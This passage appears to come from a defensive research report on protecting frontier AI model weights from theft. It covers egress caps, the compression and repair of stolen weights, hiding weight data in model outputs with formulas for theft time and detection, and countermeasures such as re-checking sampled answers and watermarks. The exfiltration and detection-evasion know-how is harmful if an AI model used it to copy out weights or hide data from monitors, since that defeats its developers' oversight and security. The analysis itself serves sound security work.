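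Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on disks once a day. Otherwise, a company would have to train each model at a single site, which limits how many chips it can use for that model.

Small models get much less protection. RAND warned that rate limits might stop being workable if much smaller models gained dangerous abilities. A cap set as a percentage of the model's size shrinks with the model, while the answers stay the same length. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A cap of five percent a year would allow 200 MB, or about one short word (six bytes) a second.

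Some valuable weights are smaller still. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises an existing model, and Rinberg puts the typical size at 10 to 200 MB. If the underlying model is public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. The thief could transfer a 100 MB adapter out in 2.4 hours under a cap of 1 GB a day, and in about ten days even at RAND's 400 KB an hour.

### The dispute over whether caps are worth it

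The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft without significantly restricting legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND still included them as an option at SL3 and a requirement at SL4.

The two sides may have been thinking of different systems. A research server that returns short results can have a very low cap with little disruption, and theft over the network would then take years. A popular chatbot has to send out so much text that its cap must be higher, which gives it less protection, and tightening the cap would affect customers. The critics are also right that a capable attacker can look for another way to get the weights out. But smuggling a disk out of a guarded building is riskier than working from abroad, so a cap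 can be useful even if it only forces the thief to try another method.

Anthropic has run a large public service with some form of egress limit since 2025, so the two are compatible. This doesn't settle the argument over how burdensome such limits are, because nobody outside the company knows how strict the limit is. At SL4, RAND recommends that companies regularly try to steal their own weights. If Anthropic or another developer published how long such an attempt took and how much legitimate traffic the limit blocked over the same period, both sides would have some evidence to use.

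## How far a model can be compressed before it is stolen

A thief needs only enough data to rebuild a model nearly as good as the original. This amount is the model's effective size, and it depends on how many of the weights the thief needs and how precise they must be. Most of the theft times in the last section are based instead on the size of the whole file.

effective size in bytes = parameters needed × bits needed per parameter ÷ 8

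Lossless compression, such as zip, doesn't help a thief much because weights are generally harder to compress than text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes. A thief can save much more space by discarding information, either by storing each weight less precisely or by leaving some weights out, but the resulting model is somewhat worse.

RAND advises treating weights as a tenth of their actual size or less, because a thief might reduce the amount to copy in two ways. Since 4-bit versions of models work decently, a thief might copy only 4 bits of each 16-bit weight. A quarter of a mixture-of-experts model, which is built from many sub-networks as Kimi K3 is, might also be enough to be dangerous. Together, these savings would reduce the effective size to a sixteenth of the file. RAND expected researchers to find further savings.

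Dividing every model's stored size by the same number gives inconsistent estimates when companies store models in different formats. A tenth of Kimi K3 is 156 GB in its published 4-bit format and 556 GB at 16 bits, although a thief needs the same information in both cases. Starting from the number of parameters gives a more reliable estimate.

### Storing each weight in fewer bits

In one common form of quantisation, the software splits the weights into groups of 128 and gives each group a scaling factor. Each weight then has to be a multiple of its group's factor, and at 2 bits the only multiples available are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Storing the scaling factor adds about an eighth of a bit per weight.

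Simple methods of storing each weight in fewer bits work well down to 3 or 4 bits, below which quality drops quickly. Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026), in *GSQ*, compressed models further by choosing the stored values so that each part of the model still produces nearly the same output on sample text. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 79.0 on five reasoning tests at 16 bits. At a little over 2 bits, it averaged 57.4 with an older method called GPTQ and 75.6 with GSQ. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama lost more with GSQ, falling from 73.7 to 68.6.

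Dadgarnia and colleagues also compressed Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that its developer already stores at about 4.5 bits per parameter. They reduced nearly all of its experts to 2.13 bits, which roughly halved their size. The model's score fell from 89.3 to 76.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but rose from 61.4 to 69.4 on a coding test. The test conditions probably explain much of that gain, because discarding information is unlikely to improve a model by eight points and the original's score of 61.4 was lower than its developer reports.

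The science score may have suffered because the sample text was mostly mathematics and code. With a more varied sample, the later Kimi-K2.6 lost only 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 2 on a mathematics contest, though Dadgarnia and colleagues left out some other tests with unstable results. In a controlled comparison on a smaller model, varied text recovered 6 of the 13 points lost to compression, which supports their explanation.

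Some models compress much less well. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) includes results for Mixtral 8x7B, an older and smaller mixture-of-experts model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 67.9 to 64.8 when its experts averaged 3 bits per weight, and to 50.3 at 2 bits. The Kimi results are more relevant to frontier models and suggest a thief could halve the size of a file already at 4 bits per weight, with some loss in performance.

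### Taking only some of the experts

A thief who wants a model for only one subject might not need all of its experts, as a service that answers questions on every subject does. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in each layer. For each subject, they ran the full model on 25 examples, scored the experts by how much they contributed, and deleted the lowest-scoring ones.

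| Experts kept in each layer | Contest mathematics | Science | Coding | Medicine | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 92.7 | 67.2 |
| 128, chosen for the subject | 79.2 | 70.1 | 61.1 | 91.7 | 66.6 |
| 64, chosen for the subject | 72.8 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 26.6 | 45.2 |
| 128, chosen at random | 8.3 | 35.0 | 21.0 | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| 64, chosen at random | 0 | 26.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

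R1 performed nearly as well with half its experts as with all of them. A quarter was enough for mathematics and science but far too few for medicine, so RAND's guess about a quarter of the weights looks right for some abilities and wrong for others. The collapse in medicine may be peculiar to R1. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 84.6 in medicine with 64 experts, compared with 87.5 with all of them. A company therefore can't be sure whether a partial copy would keep a particular dangerous ability.

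The results for randomly chosen experts are encouraging for a company that interrupts a theft. A thief must run the complete model to choose the right experts, and one whose connection is cut partway through copying gets only an arbitrary part of the file. That part would probably be worth even less than the table suggests, because the models with randomly chosen experts still had all the components that every word passes through.

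Deleting experts also works on models that are already compressed. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half the experts from a 4-bit version of Kimi-K2. The model's average on two coding tests fell only slightly, from 63.1 to 62.4, but its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.0 to 64.3, and its score for using software tools over several turns fell from 35.5 to 16.4. A thief who mainly wanted help writing attack code might accept those losses.

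If a thief could halve both the number of experts and the bits per weight without extra damage to the model, Kimi K3 would shrink from its published 1.56 TB to about 0.4 TB, a fourteenth of the size of the 16-bit version. The damage from the two steps could well add up, though, so this estimate is optimistic for the thief.

### Compressing first and repairing afterwards

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work well as it stands. A thief only needs the weights to be small while they are leaving the network, and can then expand them to full size and train the model until it recovers from the damage caused by compression.

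Ordinary services use some repair training too. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) describes how light training restored accuracy in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters after the researchers reduced some of the weights to 2 bits. Unlike a service, a thief doesn't have to keep the repaired model small and can spend much more on the repair.

Davis Brown and colleagues measured how much this freedom helps in their January 2026 paper, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They replaced groups of weights with references to a table of typical groups, then rebuilt the full model and trained it on ordinary text and sample conversations. They compared the results with AQLM, a leading compression method for services. They tested two small versions of Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of about 25.

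| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, repaired with 1 billion tokens | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, repaired with 50 million tokens | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 65.6 |
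| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | About 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits, where AQLM did no better than guessing. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, so the compressed weights still held the model's knowledge. The repair used about one seven-thousandth as much text as the original training. If that share were also enough for a model that cost $200 million to train, the repair would cost around $30,000, although that is a long extrapolation from a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

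The exam score overstates the compressed model's quality. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text, and the 1.15-bit version typically gave the correct next token only about two-thirds of the probability that the original did. Their statement that compression didn't reduce the model's performance is fair for MMLU but not for its performance overall.

The results for Qwen2-7B are much weaker. At about 1.5 bits, it lost 22 points, roughly half its advantage over guessing. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the new method was about as good as AQLM. This larger model received only a twentieth of the repair training, so the experiment can't show whether it was harder to repair or just needed more text.

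Brown and colleagues say in their abstract that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. The lower figure is close to the 14 times they tested on the smaller model. The higher one rests on Llama-3-70B, which they compressed 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight, and could rebuild with very little average error. They lacked the resources to test whether the rebuilt model could answer questions. A low average error doesn't guarantee a working model, since some weights matter far more than others and errors in early layers affect every later one. When estimating theft times, they assume 32-fold compression, and even that is slightly more than the strongest compression at which they tested a model's ability.

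They did find that larger models in the Pythia family were easier to rebuild accurately. The Llama results from Dadgarnia and colleagues are similar, with the 70-billion-parameter model losing less at 2 bits than the 8-billion one. A frontier model might therefore tolerate more compression than the Qwen models did, but these results don't show that it would still be useful at 0.1 bits. For the smallest Pythia model, the paper gives conflicting figures for where the ability to predict text starts to drop sharply, 0.1 bits in one place and 0.5 to 0.6 in another.

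Other researchers have reported extreme compression. *PocketLLM* (2025) reports a 16-fold reduction with a loss it calls acceptable after fine-tuning. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports compression to 0.5 bits per weight with degradation it calls tolerable. Both methods are meant for devices with little memory, where a mediocre model may be good enough, but a thief who wanted frontier abilities would accept less degradation.

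### What compression does to an egress limit

If a company limits outbound data to 50 GB a year, or 5 percent of the size of a 1 TB model, a thief would need 20 years to send out the whole model. If the model is stored at 16 bits per weight, a thief who could compress it to 1 bit per weight would have only 62.5 GB to send, which would take 15 months.

1,000 GB ÷ 16 = 62.5 GB

62.5 GB ÷ 50 GB a year = 1.25 years, or 15 months

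| What the thief takes | Data | Time at 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file at 16 bits | 1,000 GB | 20 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 5 years |
| A tenth, RAND's minimum discount | 100 GB | 2 years |
| A sixteenth | 62.5 GB | 15 months |
| 0.58 bits per weight, with a clear loss of ability | 36 GB | 9 months |
| 0.1 bits per weight, ability untested | 6.25 GB | 6 to 7 weeks |

Fifteen months is still much longer than the recent four-month lag of open models, so this cap would protect most of the model's commercial value.

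How much the file can shrink also depends on its storage format. If the 1 TB file already uses 4 bits per parameter, it holds 2 trillion parameters. Compressed to 1.15 bits each, they take up 288 GB, and the theft takes nearly six years.

A company can offset compression by lowering the cap in proportion. For a 62.5 GB theft to take 20 years, the cap would have to be about 3.1 GB a year, or 0.3 percent of the file. RAND doesn't make clear whether its 5 percent refers to the full size or the effective size. If the company applies the tenfold discount first, the cap is 5 GB a year and the same theft takes 12.5 years, ten times as long as if the 5 percent refers to the full size. A company that adopts the 5 percent figure should use the stricter reading.

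The thief also has to compress the weights before they leave, on machines the company controls. Brown and colleagues leave this work out of their estimates and acknowledge that the defender might detect it. Dadgarnia and colleagues needed 24 hours on eight chips to compress Kimi-K2.5. A large inference fleet has plenty of spare capacity for such a job, but its machines normally only answer requests, so anyone looking for unrelated computation should notice a day of it.

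### Defences that change the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of altering a model to make it harder to steal or to make a theft easier to trace. One of them, training the model to resist compression, achieved little. Compression exploits patterns in the weights, so the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each matrix. This made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. In the example above, that would add at most a month and a half to a 15-month theft.

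Another idea, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, is to keep changing the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This is possible because some pairs of matrices affect a model's answers only through their product. Just as 3 × 8 and 6 × 4 both make 24, a server can change both matrices and leave the product alone. Two such matrices, W_Q and W_K, help the model decide which earlier words to pay attention to. The server picks an invertible matrix O and replaces W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q and W_K with OW_K. The product stays the same:

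((O⁻¹)ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K

However, the constant product also gives an attacker a fixed reference for converting the pieces to a common form, a weakness that Shlegeris had already described. When Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer, they recovered useful weights after only tens of training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence might still make an attacker's work somewhat harder. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which raised the error in the attacker's calculations by nearly 50 percent and lowered performance on MMLU by 6 percent, but they expected a sophisticated attacker to filter the noise out.

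The researchers considered forensic watermarks the most promising of the three defences. A forensic watermark is a message hidden in small changes to the weights. Theirs held 128 bits, enough to record when and where a company had made a particular copy, and took a tenth of a second to add to one layer. If each server's copy carried its own mark, a company that found a stolen model could work out which server it had leaked from, and roughly when. The full message was still readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens.

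This was a mild test, because the repair training in the same paper used at least 40 times as much text, and a thief would also have compressed the weights, which tends to erase small variations like those that carry the message. Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The owner also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark.

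## Model outputs as a route that cannot be closed

An egress limit on a public service has to allow all the answers its customers need, even at busy hours. An attacker who controls the machines running the model can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts the attacker also controls. How useful this is to a thief depends largely on how much data the service sends out compared with the size of the model.

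### Traffic compared with model size

The best public figures for text count the tokens that models process. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's APIs handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. These counts overstate how much text the models output because they include input, which is usually much longer. They mostly reflect computing effort, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*.

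The table uses three guesses: a tenth of the tokens are output, each output token takes 4 bytes as plain text, and ten sites share the work equally. If a fifth of the tokens were output, the amounts would double.

| Service and date | Tokens processed per minute | Text sent out per day | Per site, with ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 6 billion | 3.5 TB | 0.35 TB |
| Google's APIs, third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 4 TB | 0.4 TB |
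| Google's APIs, first quarter of 2026 | 16 billion | 9.2 TB | 0.9 TB |
| Google's APIs, second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 12.7 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Google's APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion | 18.4 TB | 1.8 TB |

The OpenAI count comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, and Google's second-quarter count comes from its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The per-site estimates for autumn 2025 are consistent with a November 2025 remark by Rinberg and colleagues that data centres serving AI models often handle hundreds of gigabytes a day.

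At the latest rate, a connection with just enough bandwidth for all of this text could carry a 1.5 TB model in two hours and a 20 TB model in 26 hours. A single site would need 20 hours for the smaller model and 11 days for the larger one. A year earlier, it would have needed four to five times as long.

These totals cover all the models that Google offers through its APIs, and the most valuable one may produce only a little of the text. A company can run that model on separate machines with a tighter cap, and can also restrict who uses it. Rijo reports that Google at first released its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. A model with so few users sends out very little text, so its cap could be far lower than one based on the table.

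Images, sound and video take up much more space than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates how much data one user might receive in a day. The right-hand columns show these estimates multiplied by the 100 million daily users the paper assumes.

| Output | Per user per day | 100 million users | One of ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 3 TB | 0.3 TB |
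| One image | 1.5 MB | 150 TB | 15 TB |
| 30 minutes of speech | 29 MB | 2,900 TB | 290 TB |
| 30 minutes of video | 1.1 GB | 110,000 TB | 11,000 TB |

The image estimate no longer looks high. Alphabet said in spring 2026 that people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models since the first came out in August 2025. That averages close to 190 million images a day, or about 280 TB a day at 1.5 MB each. Half an hour of generated video a day for every user is still hypothetical, but even one image a day per user adds up to several times the size of any model in public use.

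### A forecast from 2024

In the 2024 post that proposed upload limits, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that the text a company's best model produces over its life might take up about as much data as the model itself. He reasoned that a company spending much more on running its best model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. The two budgets should therefore stay roughly in balance, which limits how much text the model produces. He thought the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

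He also supposed that a future GPT-6 would compress to 100 TB and would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. If the company could compress that output to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, everything the model ever wrote would fit into 10 TB. A thief who had to stay within that volume could never get the whole model out.

The forecast was about right on the amount of text. On the assumptions used above, Google's APIs now produce 800 trillion output tokens in about six months, though across several models. The forecast was much less accurate on model size and compression. Frontier models probably take up 1.5 to 20 TB, and the best measured lossless compression of chatbot text takes about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 800 trillion tokens take up about 290 TB, which is at least 14 times the size of the model, whereas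 the forecast was a tenth of the model's size.

Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance of being a useful defence. He later wrote that the trend towards smaller models had made it less compelling, but that reasoning models partly offset this because they produce a lot of text that the company doesn't have to send to users.

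### How long a hidden theft would take

A thief who hides data in answers can't use the whole connection. Brown and colleagues estimate the length of such a theft with a formula:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

- T is the time the theft takes, in days.
- M is the size of the model in bits. They use GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes 28.8 trillion bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses the weights, here either 1 (no compression) or 1/32.
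- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls, at most 200,000.
- s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data while still looking normal, at most 0.1.

For a text-only service, E is 240,000 bits. The thief can then extract 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 MB, and needs 6,000 days to steal the whole model. If the thief can shrink the model to 1/32 of its size, the theft takes about 188 days.

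The paper also assumes a fixed probability p of detection each day, set at 0.1 percent. The thief's chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − p)^T

which for 188 days is 0.999^188, or 83 percent. The last column below shows how much depends on p by raising it to 1 percent.

| What each user receives | Time, whole model | Time at 1/32 size | Chance of escaping, whole model, p = 0.1% | Chance at 1/32 size, p = 0.1% | Chance at 1/32 size, p = 1% |
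|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% | 15% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days | 89% | 99.6% | 96% |
| Text, images and speech | 6 days | 4 hours | 99.4% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Text, images, speech and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Adding one image a day shortens the theft about 50-fold, more than the assumed 32-fold compression does, and even that much compression is optimistic for the thief. With text alone and no compression, the theft would take more than 16 years, and the model would be worthless long before then.

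### The detection rate and the number of accounts

At a detection rate of 0.1 percent a day, the company would take about 1,000 days on average to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues base this rate on their reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low, not on any record of real attacks. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that a busier attacker might be easier to detect.

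This omission matters because, with a fixed p, the thief should always use as many accounts as possible. Suppose instead that each account adds the same small risk k, so that p = kN. For small p, the chance of escaping is roughly e^(−pT), and the number of accounts cancels out:

p × T = kN × Mc ÷ (ENs) = kMc ÷ (Es)

A thief with 20,000 accounts would take ten times as long as one with 200,000, but would run the same total risk if the daily risk is proportional to the number of accounts. If the daily risk rises faster than that, as it might when thousands of accounts behave alike, the slower theft is safer, though the model may be outdated by the time it is complete.

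The 200,000 accounts are also a guess. The researchers assume 100 million daily users and treat 0.2 percent of that number as the most accounts a thief could control before they became easy to detect. Services have grown since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) reports 1.2 billion total users, 0.2 percent of which would be 2.4 million accounts. Not all of those users are active every day, but with that many accounts the text-only theft would take 16 days instead of 188.

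On the other hand, running even 200,000 accounts that each pass for a real person every day for six months would be a huge operation. With 2,000 accounts, the text-only theft would take 51 years, and the version with images would take about a year.

The total output that reaches the thief matters most. Together, the 200,000 accounts receive a billion words a day, or about 1.3 billion tokens. That is roughly 1/3,500 of the text that Google's APIs probably send out, so a few very large business customers might receive as much. A company that looks only for large groups of small fake accounts could miss a theft through a compromised business account.

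### Compressing text before it leaves

A company can lower its cap without serving fewer customers by compressing the answers first. A small language model on the protected side predicts each token of the answer, and an identical model outside makes the same predictions to restore the text. In this scheme, called arithmetic coding, a token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten.

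*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports tests of this on real chatbot conversations. Mistral-7B, an open model, compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. Adding adapters trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, lowered this to about 0.09. In practice the system has to choose an adapter before it sees the answer, but choosing based on the user's question alone kept nearly all of the gain.

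Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible and then compressing the result gave a ratio of 0.03 to 0.04 on mathematics and coding problems. Selecting the most compressible of ten answers was less effective, with a ratio of 0.063.

The next table applies these ratios to one site that sends out 1.8 TB of text a day. It shows how long a thief using the entire cap would need to take the complete file.

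| Treatment of the text | Ratio | Data per day | Time for a 1.5 TB model | Time for a 20 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 TB | 20 hours | 11 days |
| gzip, a standard program | 0.33 | 610 GB | 2.5 days | 33 days |
| Small language model | 0.18 | 330 GB | 4.5 days | 2 months |
| With subject adapters | 0.09 | 170 GB | 9 days | 4 months |
| Short rewrite | 0.03 | 55 GB | 27 days | 1 year |

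The adapters reduce traffic by a factor of 3.7 compared with gzip, which is the fair baseline because websites already use it widely. This requires the company to run a small model twice for every answer, once on each side. The two copies must produce exactly the same probabilities, so rounding differences between chips that are harmless in a chatbot could garble the text.

Lossless compression does little against the thief in Brown and colleagues' formula, who takes only 0.6 GB a day out of 3 TB of honest text, far below even the tightest cap in the table. The hidden data is part of the answers, so lossless compression preserves it. Compression slows a thief who tries to fill the connection, but this one has to be stopped some other way.

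### Sending hints to a weaker model

A company could also keep the strong model's wording from reaching users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* introduces a scheme in which a weaker gateway model outside the protected area drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model answers each question with one bit, and the weaker model uses the answers to revise its draft. The weaker model doesn't have to send its questions, because the protected side can run its own copy of that model to work out what they are.

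At ten bits per reply, an attacker who controlled every reply would still need 1.2 trillion requests to leak 1.5 TB, and the gateway would receive meaningless advice the whole time.

The researchers used two of Anthropic's models, Haiku as the gateway and Opus as the strong model. On problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right, ten bits let Haiku recover 23 to 72 percent of the answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The results were less favorable in a control in which Haiku answered its own questions.

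| Test | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers Haiku's questions | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having Haiku reason through the problems again, which requires no strong model. Opus's answers added a few points on most tests and nothing on AIME. The last column, where a second copy of Opus wrote the questions, suggests that Haiku often asked unhelpful questions. It shows that a gateway model better at asking questions would get more out of the same ten bits, though this version wouldn't work as a defence because a company couldn't put Opus outside the protected area.

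The method currently fails too often to use alone. The researchers suggest trying it first, then a short rewrite, and then lossless compression of the full answer, but these fallbacks limit the savings. If hints were enough for 40 percent of answers and the other 60 percent were sent at a ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.054, less than a twofold improvement. A gateway could save much more by answering easy questions itself. The scheme also suits problems with a definite answer much better than requests for a story or a long program, where the customer wants the text itself.

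### Re-running a sample of answers

In their November 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to check that outgoing answers came from the model. A model chooses its words partly at random, and the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, input and seed, another machine should choose almost exactly the same words. An answer that carries hidden data has to differ from those choices somewhere.

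The company records every input, answer and seed. An isolated server selects answers at random, runs them through a trusted copy of the model and flags any token that the model was unlikely to have picked. The server can check all the tokens of an answer in one pass instead of generating them one by one, which typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. Checking 1 percent of answers therefore adds less than 1 percent to the computation.

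The match is never perfect because chips round differently. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were points where rounding could tip the choice from one token to another. A thief can still use this leeway, and the paper puts an upper limit on how much data could get through:

hidden bits in an answer ≤ sum over its tokens of log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

The thief gains log₂(1) = 0 bits when the checker accepts only one token, and one bit when it accepts two. If the thief could choose freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token would carry about 17 bits.

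Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced a thief's capacity to less than 0.5 percent of the original, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a thief who could have extracted a 1 TB model in a day would need more than 200 days.

The slowdown is smaller for Brown and colleagues' thief, because that thief is already restricted to text that looks normal. If the 0.5 percent is a share of the information the thief could send by choosing every token freely, about 0.09 bits per token remain. Stealing the weights through text alone would then take about 21 years instead of 188 days, roughly 40 times as long.

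Random checks also make the fixed detection rate of 0.1 percent look far too low. If 200,000 accounts each received one altered answer a day and the company checked 1 percent of all answers, it would examine about 2,000 altered answers a day. The thief would have to stay within the rounding leeway in nearly all of them.

False alarms could still be a serious problem. The paper gives the rate as below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent elsewhere. If a service sends out 4.6 trillion tokens a day, as Google's APIs may, and checks 1 percent of them, even the lower rate produces 4.6 million false alarms a day. Staff can act only on patterns across many tokens, such as an account or machine with too many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave companies to decide how to combine the flags, because the right method depends on how the thief spreads out the data.

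The guarantee also depends on conditions that an attacker might undermine: the checking server and the logs must be trustworthy, outsiders must be unable to predict which answers will be checked, and the thief must have no other channel, such as the timing of messages. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which adds another machine to protect. The largest model tested was about one-ninetieth the size of Kimi K3. Bigger models spread over more chips may have more rounding noise, which would give a thief more leeway.

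### Images, sound and video

All three defences were designed for text, but most of the data a modern service sends is in other formats. Image and video files are already compressed, and ten yes-or-no answers can't describe a picture in useful detail. Rinberg and colleagues tested their check only on text.

Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from those that produce pictures or speech. The language model would send a short text description over a narrow link to the other servers, which would produce the picture or speech and deliver it to the user. The wide connection would then start at machines that don't hold the language model's weights, so a thief who had broken into the language model's servers would again be limited to the text-only rate.

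The image and speech models would remain exposed, but for many companies they are less valuable or dangerous than the main model. Separation doesn't work for a model that generates images itself, because its weights have to be on the machines that produce the large files. A company with such a model could turn off image output on its most capable version and offer images only from a model whose theft would do less harm.

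## What past thefts of large digital files show

Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a frontier model over a network, so estimates of how long such a theft would take are based on arithmetic. But thieves have taken other large files, and those cases partly test RAND's assumption that the size of weights makes theft easier to notice or prevent.

Five thefts have left enough evidence to compare. The victims were the film studio Sony Pictures, the television network HBO, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Sony-owned video game studio Insomniac Games and the CIA. The CIA is included, though it isn't a company, because its investigation of its own loss was unusually frank.

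### How much the thieves took

Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, so the table separates their claims from the figures that have other support.

| Victim and year | Attackers' claim | Other evidence of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Over a dozen terabytes, later "tens of terabytes" | About 135 GB in the first four batches of documents; the attackers also released later batches and five films |
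| CIA, 2016 | None | The agency's own estimate of 180 GB to 34 TB |
| HBO, 2017 | 1.5 TB | A list of stolen items from prosecutors, with no total |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | 1 TB | 19 GB in the first release |
| Insomniac Games, 2023 | About 1.7 TB | 1.67 TB on the gang's website |

The figures for Sony are the hardest to verify. Both claims in the table come from messages that the attackers sent to a security company, according to Flashpoint's *A breakdown and analysis of the December 2014 Sony hack*. The first four batches of files they released amount to only about 1 percent of the lower claim. The attackers also circulated long lists of file names, but these prove only that they had seen the folders. In NVIDIA's case, a group called Lapsus$ similarly claimed 1 TB but began by releasing 19 GB, as DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia confirms data was stolen in hack* reports. NVIDIA confirmed to SecurityWeek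 that the intruder had taken staff login details and proprietary information, but did not say how much.

Insomniac is the clearest case because the thieves published nearly everything they took. The Rhysida ransomware gang put more than 1.3 million files online after the studio refused to pay $2 million, according to Axios' *Hackers leak game plans in Insomniac Games breach* (2023). The gang said this was 98 percent of what it had taken and that it had sold the rest, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Hackers share over 1.6 terabytes of Insomniac data, including employee personal information*. Together, the published files are slightly larger than the 1.56 TB download of Kimi K3.

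The CIA couldn't determine how much data was stolen from it. In its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, the highest estimate is nearly 190 times the lowest. TechTarget reported that the system holding the data didn't monitor users' activity and kept poor server records, which probably explains why investigators couldn't narrow the estimate.

### How the files got out

| Victim | Route | Duration | How the theft came to light |
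|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | Over the network, in pieces, from several servers | Several weeks or longer | The attackers announced themselves |
| CIA | An employee | Some time in spring 2016 | WikiLeaks announced it a year later |
| HBO | Over the network, through hijacked accounts | Up to three months | Emails from the hacker, as far as the charges show |
| NVIDIA | Unclear | Unclear, but the company dates the intrusion to a single day | The company apparently noticed it quickly |
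| Insomniac Games | Unclear | Unclear | The gang threatened to publish the files |

The Sony theft is the best test of whether anyone notices terabytes leaving a network. The attackers got in around September 2014 by tricking employees with fake emails, then obtained system administrators' passwords. *Sony Pictures* (Elkind, 2015) describes them moving through the network for more than two months. Kevin Mandia, the investigator Sony hired, concluded that they had sent the data out in chunks over several weeks to machines around the world. *The Hacking of Sony Pictures* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) says the attackers deliberately kept the uploads slow and that nobody detected them for months. Both accounts say the uploads went unnoticed because a film studio sends enormous files every day.

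Spread over two months, even 12 TB needs only a modest connection.

12 TB ÷ 60 days = 200 GB a day, or about 2.3 MB per second

That rate is less than 0.2 percent of the capacity of a 10 Gbit/s link. At the same rate, a thief could copy Kimi K3 in about eight days.

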